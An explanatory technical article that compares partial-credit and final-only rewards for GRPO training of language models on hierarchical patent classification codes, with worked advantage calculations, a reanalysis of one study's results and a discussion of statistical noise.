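# Partial-Credit and Final-Only Rewards for Training Language Models on Hierarchical Labels

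## Hierarchical labels and how a model is trained on automatic rewards

Reinforcement learning adjusts a language model according to scores for its own answers. When the correct answer is already known, a program can score the model's answer by comparing the two. If the correct answer is a label with several levels, the model can be right at one level and wrong at the next. Developers can either give weighted credit for each correct level or score only the finest one.

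Patent offices, for example, file inventions under the International Patent Classification (IPC), a scheme of nested codes. *Reasoning for Hierarchical Text Classification* (Jiang, Sun and Goetz, 2025) includes the claim for a clock signal generator, a circuit that delays a reference signal by adjustable amounts to produce several clock signals with different phases. The correct code is H03L. H stands for electricity, H03 for electronic circuitry, and H03L for the automatic control, starting, synchronisation or stabilisation of generators of electronic oscillations or pulses (World Intellectual Property Organization (WIPO), *H03L*, 2025).

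The model that Jiang and colleagues trained answered H03L. Suppose it had answered H03K instead. USPTO's *CPC Definition* (2026), the US patent office's guide to a more detailed scheme built on the IPC, defines H03K as pulse technique, which covers circuits that generate, shape and manipulate pulse signals by switching. A clock signal is a train of pulses, so H03K would be a sensible mistake. The guide assigns the control and synchronisation of generators to H03L only where the type of generator is irrelevant or unspecified, which is a fine distinction to make from the text of a claim. G01R, which includes the measurement of pulse characteristics, would be much further off. Should H03K earn partial credit, or the same zero as G01R?

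A code such as H03L is a hierarchical label, meaning that it has several levels, each narrower than the one above. The leaf is the finest level that a task asks for. The IPC divides subclasses further into 7,314 groups and 61,397 subgroups, but Jiang and colleagues stop at the subclass, so H03L is a leaf in their task. If H03L is the correct label, H03K is a near miss, meaning that it is wrong at the leaf but right at one or more higher levels.

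### From prompt to update

*Tulu 3* (2024), a report on a family of open language models, introduced the name reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR). Earlier methods trained a second model to predict which answers people would prefer and used its predictions as scores. RLVR replaces that second model with a checking function. One round of training for the clock generator runs as follows.

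1. The model receives a prompt, which contains the claim and an instruction to choose the section, the class and the subclass in turn, with a brief justification for each and every code in a marked box.
2. The policy, meaning the model in training seen as a rule that gives each possible output a probability, writes several complete answers. The sampling involves chance, so the answers differ. Each one is a rollout, and the rollouts for one prompt form a group. Jiang and colleagues sample eight.
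3. A program extracts the codes from the boxes, compares them with H03L and returns a number.
4. The training algorithm makes the better-scoring rollouts more likely and the others less likely. The updated policy then writes the rollouts for the next round.

The third step is easy to get wrong. *What Broke & Why* (Verma, 2026), a practitioner's account of many such training runs, describes a maths evaluation in which a length limit cut responses off before the model gave its boxed answer. A fallback rule then took an intermediate number from the text as the answer, which made a sound model look broken. Verma advises against letting the program guess when the box is missing.

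For the fourth step most RLVR systems use Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO), according to the survey *Reinforcement Learning for Large Model* (2025). The method comes from *DeepSeekMath* (2024), a paper on mathematical reasoning. Its predecessor needed a second network, typically about as large as the policy, to estimate how good a score to expect on each prompt. GRPO takes the average score of the group as that estimate. The advantage of a rollout, which sets the direction and size of its update, is its distance from the average in units of the group's standard deviation:

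Aᵢ = (rᵢ − mean(r₁, …, r_G)) / std(r₁, …, r_G)

Here rᵢ is the reward of rollout i, and G is the number of rollouts in the group.

If two of eight rollouts for the clock generator answer H03L and earn 1, and the other six earn 0, the mean reward is 2/8 = 0.25 and the standard deviation is √(0.25 × 0.75), or about 0.433. Each correct rollout then has an advantage of (1 − 0.25)/0.433 ≈ +1.73, and each wrong one has (0 − 0.25)/0.433 ≈ −0.58. The eight advantages sum to zero. *When Right Meets Wrong* (2026) derives the general form for right-or-wrong rewards. If a share p of the group is correct, the advantage is √((1−p)/p) for a correct rollout and −√(p/(1−p)) for a wrong one. A correct rollout therefore gets a larger advantage when fewer rollouts in the group are correct, and a single correct rollout among eight would get about +2.65.

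GRPO also limits how far a single update can move the model's probabilities. It usually adds a penalty for drifting from a fixed reference model, often the model as it was before reinforcement learning.

If all eight rollouts earn the same reward, every advantage is zero and the model learns nothing about this claim from the rewards. They give a learning signal only in a mixed group, one whose rollouts do not all have the same reward. *Are Verifier Errors Independent Within a GRPO Group?* (2026) points out that the drift penalty does not vanish along with the advantages, so the weights may still move a little when all the rewards are equal.

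### The two rewards

Both ways of scoring a hierarchical label fit one formula. For a label with n levels,

R = w₁c₁ + w₂c₂ + … + wₙcₙ

where cᵢ is 1 if level i is correct and 0 if it is wrong, and the weights w are zero or more and add up to 1. The final-only reward puts the whole weight on the leaf, so that wₙ = 1 and the rest are 0. A partial-credit reward gives some weight to the higher levels as well. Jiang and colleagues call theirs the step reward, and derive its weights from the number of categories at each level. The table uses rounder weights, chosen only for illustration: 0.2 for the section, 0.3 for the class and 0.5 for the subclass.

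| Answer (correct: H03L) | Correct levels | Final-only reward | Partial-credit reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| H03L | section, class, subclass | 1 | 1 |
| H03K | section, class | 0 | 0.5 |
| H04L | section | 0 | 0.2 |
| G01R | none | 0 | 0 |

GRPO works with either column of the table because it accepts any single number as a reward, as *SCOPE-RL* (2026) notes. But because GRPO divides by the standard deviation, when a group contains only two different scores, the advantages depend only on how many rollouts have each score, a property *Honesty Is a Race* (2026) describes. If two of the eight rollouts answer H03L and the other six answer H03K, the partial-credit scores are 1 and 0.5, and the advantages are +1.73 and −0.58. The advantages would be the same if H03K had scored 0.

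Partial credit does change the advantages when some wrong answers in a group are closer to correct than others, for instance when some are H03K and others G01R. It also matters more in versions of GRPO that don't divide by the standard deviation, such as Dr. GRPO, which *GRPO, Dr. GRPO, and DAPO Are Three Operations on One Number* (2026) analyses. Without the division, the six H03K rollouts would each have an advantage of −0.125 with partial credit, compared with −0.25 under the final-only reward.

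### One score for the whole answer

The final-only reward and the partial-credit reward each score the finished output once. GRPO then gives the resulting advantage to every token in the rollout, where tokens are the short pieces of text that a model writes one after another. Mishra, Chakraborty and Kapusuzoglu (2026) prove in *On the Policy Gradient Foundations of Group Relative Policy Optimization* that, with a single reward at the end, GRPO cannot distinguish the useful tokens in a rollout from the rest.

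The update can therefore reinforce the wrong part of a near miss. Suppose the correct label is H03L, and one rollout in a group answers H03K while the other seven answer G01R. With the illustrative weights, the H03K rollout has the highest score and an advantage of +2.65, so the update makes all its tokens more likely, including those that spell the wrong subclass. The reward formula marks the section and class as right and the subclass as wrong, but it adds the three results together before GRPO uses them. For a later update to make H03K less likely, the policy has to produce H03L in the same group, so that H03K scores lower by comparison.

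Process supervision instead scores each step of the reasoning. In the version that *DeepSeekMath* describes, a separate model rates every step, the training program normalises the ratings across the group, and each token receives the sum of the normalised ratings for its own step and the steps after it. A mistake halfway through can then lower the reward for the tokens that contain it. One common way to produce the ratings, according to the survey *Scaling Large Reasoning Models beyond Human Supervision* (2026), is to let a model continue many times from a partial chain of reasoning and to credit the latest step with the share of continuations that reach the correct answer. *VeriGate* (2026), which tries to combine the two kinds of reward, describes checks on the final answer as reliable but sparse, while a learned judge of steps gives more detail but can be biased, badly calibrated or open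 to manipulation.

A partial-credit reward for hierarchical labels is a graded check on the final answer. The name "step reward" can mislead here because the patent model writes its answer in three steps. The reward compares the three codes with the correct ones and ignores the justifications, so the model loses no reward for a poor argument for H03 if H03 is right. No learned judge is necessary, because the correct leaf determines the correct answer at every level above it.

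### Why supervised fine-tuning usually comes first

GRPO strengthens answers that the policy already produces at least occasionally. If a model has never connected circuits of this kind with the code H03L, all eight rollouts will probably fail, and so will the next eight. For this reason, supervised fine-tuning (SFT), which trains the model on worked examples with correct answers, usually comes before GRPO.

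Jiang and colleagues fine-tune twice before they start GRPO. The first stage trains on claims paired with their subclass codes, which teaches the labels. The second, which they call a cold start, trains on 6,000 claims with step-by-step reasoning written by OpenAI's GPT-5, which teaches the format. Learning the labels is the larger part of the problem. Qwen-2.5-7B, one of their two main models, named 10.1% of the US subclasses correctly before this training and 56.5% after the first stage alone.

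Other tasks show the same dependence. *Reinforcement Learning for Out-of-Distribution Reasoning in LLMs* (2025), a study of hospital billing codes, tried GRPO on models that had not had SFT. The models quickly adopted the required layout but failed to produce correct codes. With SFT first, each doubling of the number of SFT examples raised the accuracy after GRPO by about the same amount. In *Wan-R1* (2026), an untrained video model almost never produced an exact match on maze-solving tasks, and reinforcement learning from that starting point gave poor results.

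The pilot experiment in *Measuring the Marginal Value of Verifier-Based RL Beyond Supervised Fine-Tuning* (2026) compared GRPO and SFT starting from the same small model, which had a mean reward of 0.311 on the hard part of a benchmark. The mean reward was 0.314 after fifteen steps of GRPO and 0.785 after one pass of SFT through the training examples. Fifteen steps is a very short run, so the comparison is better evidence of how quickly each method improves the model than of what GRPO could eventually reach.

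SFT is not always necessary. *DeepSeek-R1* (2025) describes R1-Zero, which the company DeepSeek trained by reinforcement learning alone. Its accuracy on a mathematics competition rose from 15.6% to 77.9%. Its reasoning was hard to read and sometimes mixed English with Chinese, so DeepSeek started the training of its successor, R1, with a few thousand worked examples. In *Dense Process Supervision for Search Agents via Fact Utility Estimation* (2026), models that learned to use a search engine reached comparable scores with or without SFT first, although some runs without it collapsed into garbled output. Whether a model needs SFT probably depends largely on what it already knows. R1-Zero could solve about one competition problem in six before training, so GRPO had correct answers to reinforce. Billing codes, by contrast, rarely appear in the public text from which general models learn.

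Partial credit is another possible remedy for a lack of successes. A model that never reaches H03L may still reach H03 in some of its rollouts, and a reward that counts the class can separate those from the rest. Whether this helps in practice depends on three questions:

- Does partial credit supply a signal where there was none? After thorough SFT, many groups may already contain both right and wrong leaves, and the extra credit then has less to add.
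- Does it change which answer is best? If H03K is worth half a mark, a model that is unsure of the subclass may score higher on average with an answer that is less likely to be exactly right, which is known as hedging.
- Can a model exploit it? The section and the class are easier to get right than the subclass, and Verma warns that a reward with a range gives a model more ways to raise its score without getting more answers right.

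## Patent classification: the two rewards compared directly

In a study published in the proceedings of ACL 2026, Jiang and colleagues trained two open models, Qwen-2.5-7B and Llama-3.1-8B, once with the partial-credit reward and once with the final-only reward. The two rewards gave almost the same results. On US patents, Qwen chose the correct subclass 59.9% of the time with partial credit and 59.7% with final-only. Llama scored 59.0% and 59.3%. Jiang and colleagues conclude that the final-only reward is enough for classification tasks of this kind.

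The two versions of each model had the same data, settings and starting point, so the comparison is direct. But each version was trained only once, and the gaps between them are too small to tell apart from chance.

### The patents

The results of earlier patent classification studies were hard to compare because the studies used different collections and different levels of the scheme. Jiang and colleagues therefore built their own benchmark from the Harvard USPTO Patent Dataset. They kept only accepted US applications filed between 2011 and 2017, because the patent office had settled their codes. They used only the main IPC code for each patent.

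They then kept the subclasses with at least 50 patents, which left 500 of the 639 in the IPC, and drew 50 patents at random from each. They put 45 of each 50 in the training set and five in the test set, for a total of 22,500 training patents and 2,500 test patents. Because every subclass has the same number of patents, a model can't raise its score by favouring common codes. For the same reason, 59.9% doesn't estimate accuracy on a patent office's ordinary workload, where some subclasses are much more common than others.

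A second test set contains 2,845 patents that the European Patent Office granted in 2024. They cover 437 of the 500 subclasses, with at most ten patents in each. The training data included no European patents, so this set tests how well the models classify patents from a different office and a later period, with a different mix of subjects.

### Three stages of training

Both models went through SFT on bare subclass codes, then SFT on 6,000 reasoning examples written by GPT-5, and then GRPO. GPT-5 received the claims and the correct code, with instructions to reconstruct the path from section to subclass without proposing alternatives. People then filtered the examples.

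The trained models answer in the same form. For the clock generator, the last justification mentions a delay-locked loop with delay lines for phase control, and the last box contains H03L. Since GPT-5 always justified a known answer, its examples contain no comparison of H03L with H03K. This may partly explain why the trained models' justifications, as Jiang and colleagues found, were often generic and missed the boundaries between similar subclasses.

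The third stage was GRPO, with one pass through the same 22,500 training patents in about 700 batches of 32. The models generated eight rollouts for each patent. The table shows the accuracy on US subclasses after each stage.

| After | Qwen-2.5-7B | Llama-3.1-8B |
|---|---|---|
| SFT on bare codes | 56.5% | 56.7% |
| SFT on reasoning examples | 46.4% | 45.2% |
| GRPO, partial-credit reward | 59.9% | 59.0% |
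| GRPO, final-only reward | 59.7% | 59.3% |

Training on examples of written-out reasoning lowered both models' accuracy by at least ten points. GRPO then raised Qwen's accuracy by 13.5 points, but about ten of those only made up for the earlier loss. Jiang and colleagues cite the 13.5-point gain in describing GRPO as the main driver of the accuracy gains. Compared with plain SFT, the whole procedure added 3.4 points for Qwen and 2.3 for Llama.

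The plain SFT models did about as well as BERT-for-Patents, an older, much smaller model with extra training on patent text. BERT-for-Patents reached 56.7% after fine-tuning on the same data.

### What a near miss earns

The partial-credit reward needs a weight for each level. Jiang and colleagues set the weights with a formula:

wᵢ = log Kᵢ / (log K₁ + log K₂ + … + log Kₙ)

Here Kᵢ is the number of categories at level i. The benchmark has 8 sections, 117 classes and 500 subclasses.

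| Level | Categories | Natural logarithm | Weight |
|---|---|---|---|
| Section | 8 | 2.079 | 0.159 |
| Class | 117 | 4.762 | 0.365 |
| Subclass | 500 | 6.215 | 0.476 |

If H03L is correct, predicting H03K earns 0.159 for the section plus 0.365 for the class, a total of 0.524, while predicting H04L earns only the 0.159 for the section. Using the full IPC, with its 129 classes and 639 subclasses, would change each weight by less than 0.01.

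One of the two reasons Jiang and colleagues give for the logarithm is that it prevents an extreme imbalance between the levels. If the weights were directly proportional to the number of categories, the subclass would get 0.8 and the section only 0.013, so a correct section would add almost nothing to the reward.

Their other reason is that the logarithm reflects how much information each level carries. Picking one of 8 equally likely sections takes 3 bits of information, and picking one of 500 equally likely subclasses takes about 9. This reason is weaker because the levels are nested. The class H03 already includes the section H, so the formula counts the information in the section three times and the information in the class twice. If each level earned credit only for the information it adds, and the categories divided evenly, the weights would be about 0.335, 0.432 and 0.234, and H03K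 would earn 0.766. The formula therefore gives the subclass more weight than this reason justifies. The study compares only this one set of weights with the final-only reward, so it is unknown whether other weights would have changed the results.

The formula also doesn't specify how to check the codes the model writes in its three boxes. A program could check each box separately or work out the section and class from the last code. The choice matters only when the codes contradict each other. A rollout with the codes H, H03 and G01R would earn 0.524 by the first method and 0 by the second.

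In one of the mistakes that Jiang and colleagues print, the patent describes a turbocharger that runs on exhaust gas. The correct code is F02M, which covers the supply of fuel mixtures to combustion engines, but the model chose F02C, which covers gas-turbine plants. Both codes belong to class F02, so the answer would earn 0.524 under the partial-credit reward.

The other patent claims a DNA sequence that controls gene activity, along with plants and seeds that contain it. Its correct code is A01H, for new plants. The model predicted C12N, which includes genetic engineering. An informed reader could easily make the same mistake, but the prediction gets no credit at any level because A01H is under "human necessities" and C12N is under "chemistry; metallurgy". This kind of partial credit rewards answers that are close to the correct code in the classification scheme, which are often but not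 always close in subject.

### The results at every level

Besides accuracy, Jiang and colleagues report macro F1. A category's F1 score combines precision, the share of patents assigned to the category that belong there, and recall, the share of patents belonging to the category that were assigned to it. Macro F1 is the plain average of these scores over all categories, so a category with five patents counts as much as one with fifty. Each cell below gives the partial-credit result first and the final-only result second.

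| Test set and level | Qwen accuracy | Qwen macro F1 | Llama accuracy | Llama macro F1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| US section | 84.1 / 83.9 | 83.6 / 83.3 | 83.1 / 83.3 | 82.5 / 82.7 |
| US class | 71.8 / 72.1 | 68.5 / 69.4 | 70.9 / 71.2 | 66.0 / 65.1 |
| US subclass | 59.9 / 59.7 | 59.1 / 58.7 | 59.0 / 59.3 | 57.1 / 57.1 |
| European section | 77.4 / 77.4 | 75.8 / 76.0 | 75.5 / 76.3 | 73.6 / 74.6 |
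| European class | 63.4 / 63.6 | 59.0 / 59.2 | 61.2 / 61.2 | 55.9 / 54.7 |
| European subclass | 50.1 / 50.7 | 44.7 / 45.0 | 48.4 / 48.7 | 41.4 / 41.9 |

Partial credit does not help most at the higher levels, even though only the partial-credit reward gives separate credit for them. Section accuracy on US patents is 0.2 points higher with partial credit for Qwen and 0.2 points lower for Llama. On European patents, Qwen's section accuracy is the same with both rewards, and Llama's is 0.8 points lower with partial credit. Class accuracy is never higher with partial credit.

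Training on the partial-credit reward did not produce models that earn more partial credit on the test patents. The average each model would earn can be calculated from the weights. On US patents, Qwen trained with the partial-credit reward would earn 0.159 × 84.1 + 0.365 × 71.8 + 0.476 × 59.9, or about 68.1 out of 100, and Qwen trained with the final-only reward would also earn 68.1. Llama would earn 67.2 with the partial-credit reward and 67.5 with the final-only reward. On European patents, the final-only versions of both models are ahead by 0.3 or 0.4.

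A likely reason is that the final-only reward already teaches the higher levels indirectly. A model that writes H03L in the third box has almost always written H and H03 in the first two, and when H03L is correct, GRPO makes the whole rollout more likely.

Jiang and colleagues describe the gap between the rewards as marginal, "below 0.6%". That is not true of every column. Qwen's accuracy on European subclasses differs by exactly 0.6 points, and five of the 24 comparisons differ by more:

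- On US classes, macro F1 is 0.9 points higher with the final-only reward for Qwen, and 0.9 points higher with partial credit for Llama.
- On European sections, Llama's final-only version is ahead by 0.8 points in accuracy and 1.0 in macro F1.
- On European classes, Llama's partial-credit version is ahead by 1.2 points in macro F1, although the two versions have the same accuracy.

These larger gaps don't consistently favour one reward. Three of the five are in class-level macro F1, which is unstable here. A class with a single subclass in the benchmark has only five US test patents, so one more correct answer can raise its F1 by almost 20 points and the average over 117 classes by more than 0.1 points. A few patents in small classes could produce a gap of 0.9 points.

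The study reports the macro F1 of the partial-credit Qwen model on European subclasses as 44.7 in the main results but 44.0 in the ablations, the experiments that remove one part of the method at a time. The discrepancy is probably a typing error, but it is larger than most of the differences between the two rewards.

### How large a difference could chance hide?

A different 2,500 patents would have given slightly different scores. Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, gives the usual formula for the standard error of an accuracy, which measures how far the score would typically move from one random sample to another:

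SE = √(p(1 − p)/n)

With an accuracy p of 0.599 and n = 2,500 patents, the standard error is 0.0098, or about 1 percentage point.

That figure is for one model's score. Both versions of Qwen classified the same patents, and a patent that is hard for one is usually hard for the other. Miller recommends comparing such models question by question, which cancels some of the chance variation. The standard error of the gap is then roughly √(d/n), where d is the share of the n patents that only one version gets right. Jiang and colleagues don't report d, but Wang (2025), in *Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals*, compared a very large number of model pairs and found that on many benchmarks the standard error of the gap is about the same as that of a single model's score. By this rule of thumb, the standard error of the gap for the US patents is again about 1 point.

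Two versions of Qwen with the same starting point may well agree more often than Wang's typical pair. But even if they differed on only 10% of the patents, the standard error would be 0.63 points, which is larger than the 0.2-point gap in subclass accuracy. That gap is five patents out of 2,500. With a standard error of 1 point, the result would be compatible with a true advantage of nearly 2 points for either reward. The improvement over plain SFT is better supported, since Qwen's gain of 3.4 points is more than three standard errors.

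Chance also affects training. The random seed, a number that fixes the computer's random choices, affects things like the order of the patents and the rollouts the model samples. Two runs with the same reward but different seeds will therefore end at slightly different accuracies. Jiang and colleagues report no repeated runs, so their results don't directly measure this variation.

Other experiments give an idea of how much results vary with the random seed. *WinDOM* (Li Chen, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) used GRPO to teach a small model to click on the right part of a computer screen. Three runs that differed only in the seed had results that spread over 0.9, 0.6 and 0.4 points on three test sets. All twelve accuracy gaps between the two patent rewards are smaller than 0.9 points, and ten are 0.3 or less.

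Verma found much more variation, with a standard deviation of about 5 points between runs, and calculated that confirming a gain of 2 points would take about 99 runs of each version. The number of runs depends on the ratio of the gain to the standard deviation, so even if the standard deviation in patent training were only 0.5 points, confirming a gap of 0.2 points would still take about 99 runs with each reward. All the experiments in the patent study together used about 1,500 GPU hours, so that many repeats would not have been feasible.

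Jiang and colleagues unintentionally came close to repeating a run when they trained Llama again with the same number of unfiltered reasoning examples. All twelve of its scores were between 0.1 and 0.4 points lower. If runs vary that little, Llama's 0.8-point gap in favour of the final-only reward on European sections might not be due to chance. This evidence is weak because the second run changed the examples as well as the random choices.

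Testing several saved versions of each model from late in training and averaging the results would make the comparison more precise, and would take less compute than new training runs. In one of Wang's examples, on a software engineering benchmark, the gap between two training runs was 1.7 standard errors with a single set of answers and 3.5 after averaging over five consecutive saved versions. Averaging reduces the noise from any one moment in training, but only new runs can show how much the result depends on the seed.

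The study's practical advice is reasonable for developers with similar data and models of this size, since they have no evidence that partial credit would help and the final-only reward is simpler. But the results can't establish the stronger claim that the two rewards perform within a point of each other.

### Where partial credit had the best chance of helping

The conditions of the comparison also made a tie more likely. Both models named about 45% of the US subclasses correctly before GRPO began, so correct answers were common enough for the final-only reward to reinforce. The share was probably higher on the training patents, because the models had already seen those patents' correct codes during SFT.

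Jiang and colleagues trained models that struggled more with the task, but only with the partial-credit reward. When they skipped the first SFT stage and kept the other two, Qwen reached 50.5% on US subclasses and Llama reached 53.5%. These models had to learn most of the codes from the 6,000 reasoning examples and GRPO. A final-only run from the same starting point would have been a harder test of whether the higher levels need their own credit.

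Among the smaller models, the complete procedure with partial credit raised Qwen-2.5-3B's accuracy on US subclasses from 56.0% to 57.3%, while Qwen-2.5-0.5B's fell from 53.2% to 52.8%. Jiang and colleagues read this as a sign that their method benefits larger models more. These two models also had no final-only run, so we can't tell whether the choice of reward contributed to the difference.

They also tried the method on the Web of Science dataset of 46,985 scientific articles. The model reads an abstract and chooses one of 7 fields, then one of 134 subfields. The formula gives the field a weight of 0.284 and the subfield 0.716, so near misses get a much smaller reward than they can on patents. Qwen-2.5-7B reached a micro F1 of 87.13%, compared with 85.15% after SFT alone and 86.47% for the best earlier method. Micro F1 pools all the answers instead of averaging over categories. This run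 also used only partial credit, so the direct comparison of the two rewards covers only the patent dataset, where every patent has the same three levels, and two models of similar size.

### Bare labels without the format reward

In both versions, the total reward includes a small term that Jiang and colleagues call the format reward:

R = R_main + 0.1 × R_form

R_main is either the partial-credit or the final-only reward. R_form depends only on the answer's length. It is 0 for answers of 128 to 384 tokens. Below 128 tokens it falls in a straight line towards −1, and above 384 it falls to −1 at the 512-token limit. R_form is multiplied by 0.1, so the largest length penalty is 0.1. A correct section is worth 0.159, so an answer with only the section right scores higher than one that is wrong at every level, whatever their lengths.

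The length penalty has more influence when the main scores are equal. Standard GRPO divides by the standard deviation of the group's rewards, so even a tiny penalty then produces an update of normal size. Suppose all eight rollouts answer H03L, but one is only 64 tokens long and gets a reward of 0.95 while the others get 1. The short rollout's advantage is −2.65, as large as if it had been the only wrong answer among the eight.

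When Jiang and colleagues removed this term from the partial-credit version, the models stopped writing justifications and wrote only the codes, such as "H H03 H03L". Accuracy hardly changed. On US subclasses it went from 59.9% to 59.7% for Qwen and from 59.0% to 59.4% for Llama. All twelve of Llama's scores were 0.1 to 1.0 points higher without the justifications.

The main reward ignores the justifications, so it does not encourage a model to keep writing them. The near-identical accuracy also suggests that the justifications contributed little to choosing the right code. Qwen kept almost the whole gain over SFT, 59.7% against 56.5%, while writing bare labels, although Jiang and colleagues present the gains as a benefit of reasoning combined with reinforcement learning. Qwen still named the section and the class before the subclass, so working from the top of the scheme down may have helped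 even without explanation.

With the length term in place, the justifications for correctly classified patents were mostly sound. Jiang and colleagues checked them by hand and found that 94% were sound for the section and 95% for both the class and the subclass. Most of the errors were small, such as describing A01K, a subclass for animal husbandry, as part of a "toys domain". The figures don't cover the patents that the model misclassified, where an examiner would most need to notice a bad argument.

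The reward does not check whether a justification is true, so the quality of the justifications probably comes from the examples that GPT-5 wrote. The run with unfiltered examples supports this, because Llama's accuracy barely changed but its justifications contained more factual errors and more claims unsupported by the patent text.

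## How partial credit changes the training signal and the best answer

The patent models ended up about equally accurate with either reward, but the two rewards are not equivalent. Partial credit can create a training signal in groups where every answer has the wrong leaf label. It can also make near misses more likely, let a small credit affect training as strongly as a large one, and change which answer has the highest expected reward when the correct label is uncertain.

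How much this matters depends on what the model can already do. With the weights Jiang and colleagues chose, a near miss scores 0.159 if only the section is right and 0.524 if the section and class are right. The calculations below use these scores and groups of eight rollouts, and leave out the small length term.

### How many groups give a signal

Suppose each rollout gets the leaf right with probability p, independently of the others. All eight are right with probability p⁸, and all eight are wrong with probability (1 − p)⁸. Under the final-only reward, the chance of a mixed group is therefore

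1 − p⁸ − (1 − p)⁸

The signal density, which is the share of groups that are mixed, is about 8% when p is 0.01, 34% when p is 0.05 and 99% when p is 0.46. *DRIFT* (2026), a training method that sorts problems by difficulty, uses the same formula to define medium difficulty as a p between 0.2 and 0.8, where at least 83.2% of groups are mixed.

With partial credit a rollout can earn four different scores: 1, 0.524, 0.159 or 0. If their probabilities are q₃, q₂, q₁ and q₀, the chance of a mixed group is

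1 − q₃⁸ − q₂⁸ − q₁⁸ − q₀⁸

The table applies both formulas to three models. The first is hypothetical. The other two are Qwen-2.5-7B before any patent training and the same model just before GRPO, with probabilities taken from its accuracy on US test patents.

| Model | Leaf right | Class right, leaf wrong | Only section right | Nothing right | Mixed, final-only | Mixed, partial credit |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
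| Hypothetical beginner | 1% | 5% | 14% | 80% | 8% | 83% |
| Qwen, untrained on patents | 10.1% | 10.0% | 18.8% | 61.1% | 57% | 98% |
| Qwen, just before GRPO | 46.4% | 13.7% | 16.9% | 23.0% | 99.1% | 99.8% |

Partial credit gives the beginner model about ten times as many useful groups. For the model that Jiang and colleagues actually trained with GRPO, it raises the share of useful groups by less than one percentage point, so by this calculation final-only rewards already provided almost all the signal that partial credit could.

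However, the final-only figures are too high because the calculation treats every patent as equally hard. Suppose a model has a 2% chance of answering correctly on half of the patents and a 90% chance on the other half. Its average accuracy is still 46%, but only 36% of the groups are mixed (15% for the hard patents and 57% for the easy ones). The curve 1 − p⁸ − (1 − p)⁸ is concave, so for a given average accuracy, any variation in accuracy between inputs lowers the share of mixed groups.

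Accuracy can vary widely from problem to problem. *GRPO, Dr. GRPO, and DAPO Are Three Operations on One Number* applies the formula to 215,608 maths problems that a Llama model had attempted 64 times each. With eight attempts per group, 44% of groups would have given no signal. The model never solved 4.0% of the problems and always solved 7.2%, so no group size would help with those. Jiang and colleagues don't report how accuracy varied from patent to patent, and they measured accuracy with the model's most likely answer, whereas GRPO samples its rollouts more randomly. The true density in their final-only runs may have been well below 99%.

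Partial credit can restore a training signal to only some of the groups whose rollouts all score the same under the final-only reward. If all eight rollouts answer H03L and H03L is correct, they all score 1 under either reward. Partial credit adds signal only when every rollout's leaf is wrong. As training succeeds, a larger share of the same-score groups are all correct, so partial credit adds less.

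Two other methods can get a signal from hard inputs. At p = 0.05, doubling the group size from 8 to 16 raises the density from 34% to 56%, but requires twice as many rollouts. *Max Out GRPO Signal* (2026) describes a "dead zone" of problems that a model almost never solves, and starts the model's attempts partway through a worked solution so that some of them succeed. Unlike partial credit, both methods produce groups that contain a fully correct answer.

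A higher density doesn't guarantee more learning, either. In *Are Dense Rewards Worth Their Tokens in GRPO?*, Singh, Chen and colleagues (2026) trained six small models on maths problems in 1,668 runs. One of their methods predicted the model's chance of solving each of 24 candidate problems and trained mostly on those closest to 50%. It raised the share of mixed groups by 8 to 19 points in every setting at the standard learning rate, but accuracy rose in only some settings, and not in those where the share rose most.

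Difficulty predicted whether the method helped. It helped significantly in four of the five settings where the model was likely to fail on the average candidate, and in none of the seven others. This is mildly encouraging for partial credit, which also adds signal where a model mostly fails. However, the groups added in these experiments contained correct answers, while those added by partial credit contain only wrong answers, some better than others.

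### Which rollouts become more likely

In the clock generator example, the correct code is H03L. In one group, two rollouts answer H03K, three answer H04L and three answer G01R. Their partial-credit scores have a mean of 0.191 and a standard deviation of 0.204, so H03K has an advantage of (0.524 − 0.191)/0.204, or about +1.63. In a second group, one rollout answers H03L.

| Group | Answer | Rollouts | Partial-credit score | Advantage, final-only | Advantage, partial credit |
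|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No correct leaf | H03K | 2 | 0.524 | 0 | +1.63 |
| | H04L | 3 | 0.159 | 0 | −0.15 |
| | G01R | 3 | 0 | 0 | −0.93 |
| One correct leaf | H03L | 1 | 1 | +2.65 | +1.98 |
| | H03K | 3 | 0.524 | −0.38 | +0.51 |
| | H04L | 2 | 0.159 | −0.38 | −0.63 |
| | G01R | 2 | 0 | −0.38 | −1.12 |

In the first group, the final-only reward provides no training signal. Partial credit moves the model from G01R towards H03K. This is probably useful, because a model that reaches H03 more often has more chances to produce H03L.

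Partial credit is less clearly an improvement in the second group. Although the group contains the correct answer, partial credit makes the wrong leaf H03K more likely, whereas the final-only reward makes it less likely. The three H03K rollouts have a combined advantage of about +1.52, which is 43% of the positive weight in this update. But the model also learns that H04L and G01R are worse mistakes than H03K, which the final-only reward does not teach.

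A near miss becomes more likely only when it scores above the group's mean. An H03K rollout loses its positive advantage once the mean passes 0.524. Just before GRPO, Qwen's test accuracy was 77.0% for the section, 60.1% for the class and 46.4% for the subclass, so its average score would have been

0.159 × 0.770 + 0.365 × 0.601 + 0.476 × 0.464 ≈ 0.56

A near miss with the right class therefore already scored slightly below average, and in many groups both rewards would have made it less likely. This may be another reason why the two patent models had such similar results. On harder patents, where the mean was lower, near misses could still become more likely.

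### Small credits and full-sized updates

Developers might expect to keep near misses under control by giving them a small weight. In standard GRPO this often fails, because a group with only two different scores has the same advantages whatever the gap between them. Suppose k of the G rollouts in a group earn a credit w and the rest earn nothing. The mean is wk/G and the standard deviation is w√(k(G − k))/G. The advantage of a rollout that earned the credit is then

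(w − wk/G) / (w√(k(G − k))/G) = √((G − k)/k)

and w has disappeared. If one rollout answers H04L and the other seven answer G01R, the H04L rollout has an advantage of +2.65, the same as a single correct answer among eight. A section weight of 0.001 would give practically the same result. The only limit is a tiny constant that implementations usually add to the standard deviation to avoid dividing by zero.

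*Spurious Advantage Hidden in GRPO* (2026) warns that a rare success gets a large advantage even if the model succeeded by luck. Partial credit makes lucky successes more common. A model that guessed among the eight sections at random would get at least one section right in 66% of its groups. Training would strongly reinforce the rollouts with the correct section, including whatever class, subclass and justification they contained.

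Without division by the standard deviation of the group's scores, the size of the update again depends on the weight given to partial credit. When a group of G rollouts has only two distinct scores, the update is a fixed contrast between the k better rollouts and the rest, multiplied by a number that sets its size. Extending the derivation in *GRPO, Dr. GRPO, and DAPO Are Three Operations on One Number* to a credit w gives √(k(G − k))/G for this number with the division and wk(G − k)/G² without it.

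| One rollout stands out from seven that score 0 | With division | Without division |
|---|---|---|
| It has the correct leaf (score 1) | 0.331 | 0.109 |
| It has only the correct section (score 0.159) | 0.331 | 0.017 |

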